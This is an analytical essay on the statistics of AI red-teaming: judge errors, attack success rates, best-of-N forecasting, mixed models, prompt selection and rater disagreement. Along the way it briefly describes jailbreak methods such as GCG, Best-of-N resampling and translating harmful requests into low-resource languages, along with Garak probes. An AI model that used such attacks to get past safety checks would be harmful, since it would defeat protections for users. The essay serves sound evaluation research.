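Wan and colleagues traced such a disagreement to its causes. On responses to the GCG attack, their human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference well within chance. The classifier from HarmBench gave 4.4% and 1.9%, largely because it missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, most of them refusals to help make weapons. Only the moderation tool's gap remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other six judges put the two models within a point of each other,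 so most choices of judge would have done no damage here. (The human labels came from one person, so they are not a perfect standard either.)

Some disagreements between judges reflect different definitions of harm rather than mistakes. One judge may score whether the model did what the user requested, and another whether the output could plausibly hurt anyone. An obviously absurd fake news story would count as harmful under the first definition but not the second. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

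Different definitions of success probably explain part of the largest gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between scoring methods. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. This attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when scored by a search for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. A phrase search correctly finds no refusal in such responses, but few people would call them harmful.

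Judge errors can vary between attacks as well as models. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had already marked harmful. On a balanced sample of these, four other judges often did little better than chance. Their accuracy on ordinary responses would be higher, because the sample excludes the refusals that any judge can recognise. But on one model, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a prompt, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

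### Why repeated attempts require a model

Supporters of mixed models can accept the distinction between one attempt and many, and argue that it strengthens their case. Suppose a red team finds a success rate of 1% per attempt and wants to know what share of prompts would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts. If every prompt has a 1% chance each time, the expected share is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

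Now suppose that one prompt in fifty succeeds half the time and the rest never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%. But after 50 attempts per prompt, the share of prompts that have succeeded at least once is almost certainly 2%.

In general, if prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the rate after K attempts is

(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ]

This sum depends on how much the pᵢ vary between prompts as well as on their average. A mixed model can estimate that variation from repeated responses. Defining success as "at least one harmful response in 50 attempts" makes the question clear, but without an estimate of the variation, the red team can answer it only by making all 50 attempts.

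Real prompts fall somewhere between the two cases. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced different verdicts on different attempts, and the rest always produced the same one. (Some of the changes came from the judge's own inconsistency.)

Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment with 49 settings also supports the case for better models. At higher temperatures, many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one, while others became less likely to succeed. These changes explain the higher success rate over 49 attempts, which the average alone could not explain.

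In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the prompts' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of goals the attacker has not achieved is roughly proportional to N^(−α). If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the remaining goals unachieved. A smaller α means slower progress, because more prompts have a success probability close to zero.

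One study used 100 attempts per prompt to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. It also found an attack on GPT-4.1 mini that was weaker than another attack at one attempt but stronger at 15, so a ranking based on single attempts would have misled anyone worried about persistent attackers.

The forecast depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its variance. In the example with one vulnerable prompt in fifty, a beta distribution with the correct mean and variance predicts a rate of 4.5% after 50 attempts, more than twice the true 2%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that a single beta distribution could not describe its data, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely did. The paper therefore draws no conclusions beyond the 100 attempts in its data.

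The judge's errors also affect a forecast. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a judge had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent, it would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts against a model that never complied. This is a worst case. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses and misjudging one of them did not change the result.

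### Whether a model brings the estimand into the open

Modellers also reply that writing down a statistical model forces the analyst to decide what the test is estimating. NIST makes this case for its own approach, saying that it formalises both the assumptions and the measurement targets of an evaluation. An analyst who fits a mixed model must decide which factors to treat as samples from a wider population, whereas someone who publishes only a 10% attack success rate can avoid that decision.

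*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that the critics' diagnosis is qualitative and does not measure how far the evidence falls short or identify where more data would help.

The critics can answer that a mixed model makes only part of the estimand explicit. Its equation doesn't define "harmful" or specify how many attempts led to each verdict. An analyst could fit the same equation to an expert's verdicts on single responses or to a phrase search's verdicts on the best of 392 attempts, and would get an estimate and an interval in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with this kind of systematic mismeasurement than with sampling error.

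Using more prompts can then make a false difference more convincing. If models A and B each give one response to 200 prompts, the false gap between 6.4% and 14% is about 2.5 standard errors, treating the two sets of verdicts as independent. With 2,000 prompts, it is about eight. A cautious reader might doubt the result of the smaller test, but hardly anyone would doubt that of the larger one, even though its narrow interval would be centred on a difference that does not exist.

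The critics are right that definitions should come before models. Stating the success criterion and the number of attempts takes little effort, and no later analysis can supply them. But the critics' remedy for judge error is partly statistical, since they recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack and correcting the rates where those errors differ. A mixed model can include this correction if people have labelled some responses from every tested model. For a red team comparing models A and B, those labels would be a better use of money than another thousand prompts. With labels for 300 of model B's harmless responses, the team could estimate the judge's 10% false-alarm rate to within about 3.4 points, enough to show that it is well above the 2% rate for model A.

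## Whether results carry over to prompts that were not tested

An evaluator who treats prompts as random effects is making a claim about prompts that were not tested. One objection is that red teams choose their prompts rather than draw them at random from any population.

Psychologists raised the same objection to Clark. An experimenter who needs 20 nouns of similar length and frequency searches a dictionary until 20 fit, and may use every noun that qualifies. The 20 nouns then don't clearly represent any larger set, and some psychologists concluded that words could be treated as a fixed factor. Thirty years after Clark's paper, *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) still found "quite a bit of confusion" about how to analyse such experiments.

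But the objection would also rule out generalising to people. Most studies recruit volunteers, or students who need course credits, and *The population model and the randomisation model of statistical inference* (2025) points out that this involves no well-defined sampling procedure either. It describes an alternative based on random assignment. For example, a red team could split 200 prompts at random between two models. The random split would justify comparing the models on those 200 prompts, but not generalising to other prompts.

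### Exchangeability as a judgement

Bayesian statisticians justify claims about untested prompts through exchangeability, which does not require random sampling. Prompts are exchangeable if, before seeing the results, the analyst considers every ordering of the same results equally probable. With three prompts, for example, "harmful, safe, safe" must be as probable as "safe, safe, harmful". *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem'* (2015) treats the assumption as a choice to ignore everything about a population except the values in the sample. The analyst can make this choice for the whole population or separately within groups.

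A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects this judgement to ordinary statistical models. If a sequence of yes/no verdicts is exchangeable and could continue indefinitely, the probability of any particular sequence of n verdicts, k of them harmful, has the form

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

An analyst who accepts exchangeability must therefore reason as if each verdict were an independent draw at an unknown harm rate θ, with F describing the analyst's uncertainty about θ. *Modelling*, a textbook chapter by Bernardo and Smith, explains how judgements of exchangeability justify talking about parameters and random samples.

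Partial pooling requires only that the tested prompts or scenarios be exchangeable with one another. To generalise to untested prompts, the analyst must also believe that those prompts are exchangeable with the tested ones. That is hard to believe if the red team discarded every prompt it expected to fail.

In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable, since records showed that they differed widely. Andrew Gelman replies in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) that exchangeable does not mean identical. A model can include known differences, such as schools' earlier results, as predictors, and the schools then need to be exchangeable only after accounting for those differences. For prompts, the predictors might be language, type of attack and the writer's expertise.

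Differences that the analyst has not thought of are harder to allow for. As a commenter on Gelman's post points out, treating results as exchangeable means ignoring their order. Suppose 4 of a red team's first 100 prompts get harmful responses, and 16 of its next 100 do. An analyst who treats all 200 as exchangeable expects the next prompt to succeed about 10% of the time. If the team is learning what works, 16% is a better guess.

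Social scientists have had a similar dispute about mixed models for people grouped in larger units. Lucas argues that the estimates are biased unless the researcher sampled the groups properly, a view that The Monkey Cage's *Yes, worry about generalizing from data to population* (2013) calls "unnecessarily alarmist". His worry is justified when the choice of groups depends on the outcome, as when a red team keeps only the prompts that worked. But a simple average over those prompts is just as biased an estimate of how often other prompts work, so this is no reason to prefer averages to mixed models.

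### Where the prompts come from

A program that fills in a template can draw its prompts at random. For example, one attack in Garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, asks a model to repeat a word forever. If a program picks 50 words at random from a list of 10,000, the average result estimates the success rate for the whole list without any judgement of exchangeability. The estimate applies only to that template and that list. Filling five templates with 40 words each produces 200 prompts, but any generalization to other templates still rests on a sample of five.

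A language model can also generate the prompts. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, trained two language models to write new questions of a chosen difficulty, and each wrote 1,000 questions in the style of the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. For eight AI models, abilities estimated from the original questions correlated at about 0.81 with those estimated from the generated ones. The two sets measure something similar, but some models could still rank differently on them. A random sample of generated prompts represents what the generator writes, which may differ from what attackers write.

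Prompts written by people can stand for other prompts that the same people would have written under the same instructions. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, observe that testers often build adversarial prompts iteratively around a vulnerability, so the prompts depend on one another. To generalise to other writers, a red team needs several writers and a random effect for writer in the statistical model. Ten people who write 20 prompts each are much better for this purpose than one person who writes 200.

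A developer can also draw a random sample from its logs of real use, which supports a claim about the harm rate for that product, period and model. Linguists have a similar choice between experiments and collections of natural text, and Van de Velde, De Pascale and Speelman argue that natural data can reduce problems of generalisability but has drawbacks. In logs, a few heavy users may supply many of the prompts, so the analyst should cluster the results by user. Harmful requests are also rare, and a sample of 200 prompts may contain no harm at all. Finally, users learn what to try on a particular model, so replaying their old prompts on its successor misses whatever they would have tried on the new one.

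### Prompts adapted to one model

An attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until it breaks a model ends up with a prompt specific to that model. If a red team does this separately for models A and B, the prompts are nested in models. Truong and colleagues warn that average attack success rates are not a reliable way to compare two models when the evaluator adapts prompt difficulty in this way.

In the logistic mixed model, a verdict's log-odds depend on the sum β_m + p_i, where β_m is the model's tendency to cause harm and p_i is the prompt's strength. If models A and B share no prompts, adding 1 to A's tendency and subtracting 1 from the strength of each of A's prompts leaves every probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot distinguish a more harmful model from stronger prompts. A random effect for prompt does not solve this problem, because it assumes that both sets of prompts have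 the same average strength and so attributes the whole difference in results to the models.

The red team can still compare how well the same attack method does against models A and B. The units are then complete runs of the attack, each with its own goal and the same number of attempts, as specified in the threat model. The two models do not need to face the same prompts.

Another option is to test model B on the prompts that drew harmful responses from model A. This restores the crossing, but it biases the comparison against model A. Suppose A and B are equally safe, each with a harm rate of 10% and the variance components of the illustrative test. Attackers give 1,000 candidate prompts to model A once each and keep the 100 that draw a harmful response. They then collect one new response to each of these prompts from A and one from B, using a different rater for every response.

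The chance of a harmful response to a kept prompt is (0.10² + c)/0.10, where c is the covariance between the new verdict and the verdict that led the attackers to keep the prompt. For model A, the two verdicts share a scenario and a prompt, so c is 0.008 + 0.022 = 0.030. For model B, they share the scenario but only the 0.012 of prompt variance common to both models, so c is 0.008 + 0.012 = 0.020.

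| Prompts and responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 kept prompts, original responses | 100% | Not tested |
| The 100 kept prompts, new responses | 40% | 30% |

The drop from 100% to 40% is regression to the mean, because many of the prompts worked the first time partly by luck. Sampling new responses removes that luck, but model A still looks ten points worse than model B, which is equally safe, because the attackers chose prompts that suit A's particular weaknesses and some of those prompts work less well on B.

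One remedy is to search for prompts on both models with equal effort, then replay both sets on both models. In the example, each model would have a 40% harm rate on the prompts selected on it and 30% on the others, so both would average 35%. The analyst can also add a fixed effect for whether a prompt was selected on the model answering it, which here would capture the ten-point disadvantage. Selecting prompts on a third model would also be fair, unless that model is closely related to A or B.

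None of these remedies recovers the original 10%. To do that for model B, the team also has to test a random sample of the 900 rejected candidates. B would respond harmfully to about 7.8% of these, and weighting the two groups by size gives 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 7.8% ≈ 10%. This works only if the team kept a record of the rejected candidates and drew from a fixed pool. There is no fixed pool when an attacker rewrites each prompt in response to the model's last answer.

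### How far away the new prompts are

An untested prompt may belong to a scenario the red team has tested, such as an eleventh request for help with phishing after ten others. It may also come from a new scenario, or use a new kind of attack, such as instructions hidden in a web page when every tested prompt came directly from the user.

With the panel fixed, the partial pooling calculation for the illustrative test estimates a tested scenario's harm rate with a standard error of about six percentage points. For a new scenario, the best estimate is the overall average of 10%, with a standard error of about nine points. The larger error includes the variance between scenarios, which the team can estimate because it tested 20 of them. It could not estimate that variance from 10,000 prompts written for one scenario, because they would only show how much prompts vary within that scenario.

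The same applies to kinds of attack. If all 200 prompts use the same kind, the team has a sample of one from the population of kinds and can't estimate how much success rates vary between them. Software will still fit a mixed model without a term for the kind of attack, but that model assumes that all kinds work equally well, and its interval will be the same whether or not that is true.

### Similar prompts

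Llewellyn and colleagues studied new prompts that resemble tested ones. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and used a standard algorithm to group nearby prompts into clusters. Their Bayesian model treats the number of clusters as unknown and gives all prompts in a cluster the same chance of success. The model averages over clusters to get the overall rate, so a cluster of 30 near-copies has no more weight than a single unusual prompt.

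The method was tested on four sets of Garak attacks with 36 to 64 prompts each, using 25 responses per prompt from two small, older models. It reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with methods that ignore clustering among prompts. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The largest improvement was on an attack that tries to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal. Clustering also changed the comparison between the two models:

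| Attack success rate averaged over | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 31% | 21% |
| Clusters based on embeddings | 26% | 24% |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% | 23% |

Mamba looks ten points more vulnerable in the first row and three points less vulnerable in the last. Llewellyn and colleagues describe their method as a correction, but it also changes the estimand. Weighting clusters equally makes sense if the red team accidentally wrote many copies of some attacks. A forecast of harm in real use should weight each kind of prompt by how often people send it, which neither average does.

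The intervals are also narrower than expected. Mamba's shrank from 22%–40% to 24%–28%, although fewer independent prompts should mean more uncertainty about the wider population. The statistical model includes chance variation in the responses and uncertainty about the number of clusters, but it does not treat the clusters as a sample from a larger set, so its intervals describe only these clusters.

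The reductions in error were also shown only for new prompts in known clusters, because Llewellyn and colleagues split the data so that every cluster contributed prompts to both the training and test sets. Clustering may help less on other safety benchmarks. On a measure of clustering where 0.5 means none and 1 means strong clustering, the Garak sets scored between 0.73 and 0.88, while three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66.

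### Predicting results from a prompt's text

A prompt's text can also help predict its difficulty. Truong and colleagues analysed responses from 172 language models to 22 datasets, including AIR-Bench. They trained a linear model to predict each question's Rasch difficulty from its embedding. They call this amortised calibration because a new question's difficulty can then be predicted without collecting responses to it. On held-out questions, the predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties estimated from responses.

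Researchers often measure such predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In a separate test with difficulties estimated from responses, Truong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.78 for the Rasch model and 0.5 for the average score. The average is a weak baseline here, because it gives the same prediction for every question and so cannot score above 0.5 for a single AI model.

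Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied transfer between benchmarks with 41 language models, using only mathematics and science questions. For mathematics, they divided ability into 35 components, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and labelled each question with the components it required. They predicted answers to unseen questions from these labels and each model's estimated abilities. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark. For questions from a different benchmark, it was between 0.77 and 0.86 according to the paper's abstract, or between 0.77 and 0.81 according to its results section.

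That loss is small, but all three benchmarks in the main test covered mathematics, and two came from the MMLU family. The test resembles moving from one set of phishing prompts to another more than moving from phishing to bomb-making.

Predictions transferred much less well between more varied scenarios. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, used a multidimensional IRT model in which both the question's text and the AI model's abilities affect the result:

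logit P(correct) = α_i + u_i · φ(e_j)

Here α_i is AI model i's baseline in a scenario, e_j is the embedding of question j, φ converts the embedding into a few features, and u_i contains AI model i's ability on each feature. They fitted this equation to one scenario at a time and used it to predict results in the same scenario and in ten others. The scenarios they discuss by name test factual knowledge, mathematics and question answering, and all responses are marked right or wrong.

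Within a scenario, the equation ranked AI models well on a given question and ranked questions well for a given AI model. Across scenarios, how well it ranked AI models depended on the pair of scenarios, and its rankings of questions for a given AI model were often close to guessing. Shang and colleagues summarised each set of AUCs by its 90th percentile, so where question rankings were close to guessing, even the better results in the set were poor.

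This suggests that testing models in one scenario may help a red team judge which is safer in another, but gives little indication of which prompts will make that model fail there. The evidence is indirect, because Shang and colleagues discuss questions of ability, and refusals may transfer differently. Llewellyn and colleagues used attacks, and Truong and colleagues included a safety benchmark, but neither group tested whether harm rates in some safety scenarios predict those in others.

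### Leaving out a whole scenario

A red team can test this directly on its own table with leave-one-scenario-out validation. For the illustrative test, the procedure is:

1. Remove one scenario with all its prompts and ratings.
2. Fit the model to the other 19 scenarios.
3. Predict the harm rate that the team will observe in the missing scenario, with a 95% prediction interval.
4. Compare the prediction with the observed rate.
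5. Repeat for each of the other scenarios.

With the panel fixed, the prediction interval for a missing scenario has to cover the variation between scenarios (variance 0.008), the noise in that scenario's own rate (0.0057) and the uncertainty in the average of the other 19 (0.0007). These variances sum to 0.0144, so the standard deviation is 12 percentage points and the interval runs from zero to about 34%. On average, one scenario in 20 should fall outside its interval.

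An analyst who left out the random effect for scenario would treat all the prompts as independent and calculate a standard deviation of about eight points. The interval would then end at about 26%, and three or four scenarios in 20 would fall outside it. The procedure can therefore reveal a missing level in the model. It can also show whether a predictor, such as the type of attack or the text of the prompts, helps the model generalise. The predictor has not helped if the error is no lower than it would be from predicting the average of the other 19 scenarios.

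Holding out random prompts would not reveal this problem. If the red team removed 20 of its 200 prompts at random, nearly every scenario would still have at least eight prompts in the training data, so the test would cover only new prompts in known scenarios.

Research on attack detectors, which classify prompts as malicious or harmless, shows that random splits can overstate performance on new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained such detectors on 18 datasets. A detector that used one AI model's internal activations as input had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Across four AI models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

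The detectors had partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But the drop was also large, at 12.5 points, on a group of datasets containing both kinds of prompt. Several standard methods for making classifiers generalise better did not close the gap.

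*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports an even larger drop. Its detector was right 100% of the time on a random tenth of its data, but 75.5% of the time on a test made up mostly of three attack types missing from its training data. Near-copies may have contributed to the perfect score, since 70.1% of the prompts in the random test shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

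These studies used safety data, but they measured whether a detector recognises an attack, not whether a model responds harmfully to it. Harm rates could carry over to new prompts better or worse than detector performance does, so a red team can use the same method but should not assume a drop of the same size.

With only 20 scenarios, the validation is also a fairly weak test. Even if the model is correct, three or more scenarios will fall outside their 95% intervals about 8% of the time, so a team that sees three should investigate before rejecting the model. A good result has limits too, because the left-out scenario comes from the same team as the other 19, and another team might have thought of something quite different. Two teams can check this by each predicting the harm rates in the other's scenarios before seeing the results.

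A red team can test the largest extrapolation, to a new kind of attack, by leaving out each kind in turn and predicting its results from the others. This requires several kinds. With three, the team gets only three predictions, which might reveal a gross failure but cannot show that the intervals have the right width. A team that has tested only one kind cannot run this check and should report its harm rate as a rate for that kind of attack.

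## Whether disagreement between raters is error or information

An evaluator who generalises to untested prompts also has to decide whose judgement of harm the result describes. Raters often disagree about the same response. Evaluators commonly treat this disagreement in one of three ways, and each implies a different statistical model.

The simplest approach is to treat raters as interchangeable instruments that each read a little high or low. A rater's strictness is then a random effect with a mean of zero, and averaging over more raters gradually removes its influence on the result.

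An evaluator can instead treat raters as members of a public who disagree for reasons, such as their age or background. The model then splits rater j's strictness into two parts:

r_j = γ_g + u_j

Here γ_g is the average strictness of the rater's group g, and u_j is how far rater j differs from that average. The analyst can then weight the groups by their shares of the population.

A panel of experts can also define the standard, just as a court's ruling is whatever its judges decide, even if other judges might have voted differently. Each rater's strictness is then a fixed effect.

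The choice changes the uncertainty of the 10% harm rate in the illustrative test:

| Raters are | Rater term in the model | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable instruments | Random | 0.039 | 2.4% to 17.6% |
| Members of a public | Random, with group predictors | 0.033 | 3.5% to 16.5% |
| The panel that sets the standard | Fixed | 0.026 | 4.9% to 15.1% |

The middle row assumes that group membership explains half of the rater variance of 0.004, and that a new panel would have the same mix of groups.

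### Rater severity

Psychometricians call a rater's general strictness severity. The many-facet Rasch model adds a severity term for each rater to the ordinary Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use it for ratings of hate speech in this form:

log(p_k/p_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side compares the probabilities that rater j gives comment n a score of k or k − 1 on question i. θ_n is the comment's hatefulness, δ_i is the question's difficulty, α_j is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to score k. In this notation, a more severe rater flags less, so "severe" means the opposite of "strict" in the everyday sense.

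With a single yes/no question about harm, the formula reduces to

logit P(harmful) = h_n + r_j

where h_n is the harmfulness of response n, and r_j is positive for a rater who flags more than average.

Suppose that every response from model A has a harmfulness of −2 and every response from model B has −1, so B is worse. A strict rater has r = 1 and a lenient rater has r = −1. They would mark these shares of responses harmful:

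| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | 5% |
| Model B | 50% | 12% |

If the strict rater reads only model A's responses and the lenient rater reads only model B's, the red team sees harm rates of 27% for A and 12% for B. It concludes that A is more than twice as harmful, although either rater would have found B worse if they had read both models' responses.

The team cannot correct this from those two figures, because a stricter rater and a more harmful model have the same effect on them. It can correct it if both raters also read some of the same responses. On model A's responses, the strict rater's logit is 2 higher than the lenient rater's. The lenient rater's 12% for model B is a logit of about −2, so adding 2 gives about 0, or 50%, which is what the strict rater would have reported.

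This correction needs many responses that both raters have rated. If both rate the same 100 of model A's responses, and the strict rater marks 27 harmful and the lenient rater 5, the 95% interval for the difference in severity runs from 0.95 to 2.95. Model B's corrected rate could then be anywhere from 26% to 72%, so the team could not be sure that B is worse than A. Giving each rater a random half of each model's responses prevents the problem and takes less work.

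The formula also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that, in the Rasch tradition, data that do not fit the model are a sign of a problem with the raters, the questions or the concept, rather than a reason to adjust the model. An analyst can look for the problem by adding a term for each rater-question pair.

### What a diverse panel disagrees about

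*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024) analysed 101,286 ratings of the 1,340 adversarial conversations in the two DICES sets. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 96 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but 36% of the 25 White raters. If those percentages held for larger populations, a majority of five randomly chosen Black raters would call the reply unsafe 84% of the time, compared with 25% for five White raters.

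Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian mixed models with random effects for rater and conversation, and with race or ethnicity, gender, age and education as group predictors. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

Allowing for such combinations of characteristics barely improved the model's predictions, and some of the groups were very small. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated 3.1 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7. The study had only ten Indigenous raters in total.

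A many-facet analysis of the smaller DICES set also found differences by race. Asian raters called 39% of conversations unsafe and White raters 29%. The set has 36,400 ratings, but this comparison depends on only 21 Asian and 25 White raters. The estimated difference in severity was only 2.2 standard errors. The gaps between groups also varied by conversation topic.

Neither analysis has a term for each pair of rater and conversation. With only one overall verdict per pair, such a term would be hard to distinguish from a rater's inconsistency. But Homan and colleagues let raters differ in how strongly they reacted to conversations that an expert had graded as more harmful, and this improved the predictions slightly. Raters therefore seem to differ in more than their overall strictness.

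Group predictors can show which groups of raters disagree, but they can't determine whose view should count. A developer could reasonably use the average of the whole population or give extra weight to the people a response insults.

### Whether experts agree

An expert panel is most useful as a standard if another panel would reach similar verdicts. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* offers some evidence on how much clinicians differ. Its 43 participants, three of them trainees, played fictional clients at risk of suicide. They put scripted statements into their own words, sent them to the language model OLMo-2-32b, and marked whether each response had certain features. This produced 829 annotated responses.

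The researchers fitted a logistic mixed model for each feature, with crossed random effects for clinician and statement. Two features were present so often that their estimates are unstable. The other three had these variances on the logit scale:

| Feature of the response | Variance between clinicians | Variance between statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the risk | 1.99 | 0.05 |
| Invites the user to keep talking | 2.01 | 0.65 |
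| Refers the user to a specific resource | 0.65 | 0.68 |

A variance of 1.99 is large. If an average clinician has a 50% chance of marking that a response acknowledges the risk, a clinician one standard deviation above the average has an 80% chance, and one standard deviation below has a 20% chance. Clinicians differed less over the most concrete feature, whether the response included a specific resource such as a crisis hotline.

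However, these variances measure more than severity. Each clinician rated only the responses to their own prompts, so a clinician whose wording drew vaguer responses would look strict. No two clinicians rated the same response, so the model cannot separate disagreement over particular responses from other sources of variation. The researchers warn that such disagreement could distort their estimate of the clinician effect. In an earlier study, three clinicians applied the same criteria to the same responses and agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

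Other studies in which experts read the same responses have had mixed results. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, was only 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most over suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context.

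By contrast, three clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Experts can therefore agree about suicide risk under some rubrics, but their agreement doesn't prove that the rubric is right.

Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging ratings nor enlarging the panel can resolve disagreements like those between their psychiatrists. A larger panel would still give a more precise estimate of the average psychiatrist's view, which is useful if that average is the estimand. But the average may be a compromise that no psychiatrist would defend. A developer who wants experts to set the standard may have to choose between clinical approaches and write that choice into the rubric.

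A much larger study, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), suggests that severity is a small part of expert disagreement. It covers 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI responses met medical criteria. Differences in severity between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combines differences between cases, disagreement over particular cases, and inconsistency.

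By a rough calculation, correcting for each physician's severity would leave almost all the disagreement in place. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes/no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate of disagreement, or 0.11. Differences in the physicians' severity account for 0.0043 of that, or about 4%.

Some of the disagreement came from the prompts. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a prompt was ambiguous or lacked context as when it involved no uncertainty. Disagreement was no higher than usual when the medical question itself was unsettled. A red team can reduce the disagreement that comes from unclear prompts if it clarifies them or adds context, and it doesn't need to decide which physician is right.

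### Tracking raters across responses

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how differences between raters affect the repeatability of comparisons between AI models. They simulated two models that imitate human verdicts. Model A drew its verdicts from the human data. Model B did the same, except that 30% of its verdicts were randomly altered, so a good test should detect that A is better.

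One method of resampling the human data drew a set of raters and kept each rater's verdicts on all the conversations. The other drew raters afresh for each conversation, so it didn't keep one person's verdicts together. With 5,000 DICES ratings, the lowest p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 with the first method and 0.019 with the second.

The effect was larger on a set of social media comments that people rated in batches of 20. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when ignoring the batches and 2,500 when accounting for them. Ignoring who gave each rating therefore makes a result look more repeatable than it is. Resampling whole raters accounts for both their severity and their reactions to particular conversations, but it does not show how much each contributes.

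### Whether automated judges can be random effects

Automated judges also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that 12 judges scoring essays differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a severity scale calibrated with 11,143 people, and all nine flagged hate speech more readily than the median person.

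But evaluators do not draw judges at random. They usually pick two or three well-known models, and this is too few to estimate how much judges in general vary. Suppose that the estimated standard deviation of severity between judges is six percentage points, that severity follows a normal distribution, and that the evaluator measured each judge's severity perfectly. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation would be:

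| Number of judges | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 38 |
| 5 | 4 to 17 |
| 10 | 4 to 11 |
| 30 | 5 to 8 |

With three judges, the data are consistent with almost any amount of variation between them. Harrison and colleagues advise at least five groups for a random effect and warn that with fewer, the estimated variance can collapse to zero. The model would then treat the judges as identical.

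Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, is less worried about having few groups. In simulations, it made the variance hard to estimate but had little influence on the fixed effects, which are often what researchers care about. This is reassuring when comparing two AI models scored by the same judges, because the judges' general severity cancels out, but less so when estimating a single model's harm rate, whose uncertainty depends directly on the variance between judges.

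Judges can also share a bias, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 10%, automated judges overestimate it by four points on average, and individual judges vary around that average with a standard deviation of three points. Averaging 100 judges would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points, but the estimate would still be centred on 14%. The random effects have a mean of zero by definition, so they capture how judges differ from one another but not the bias they share.

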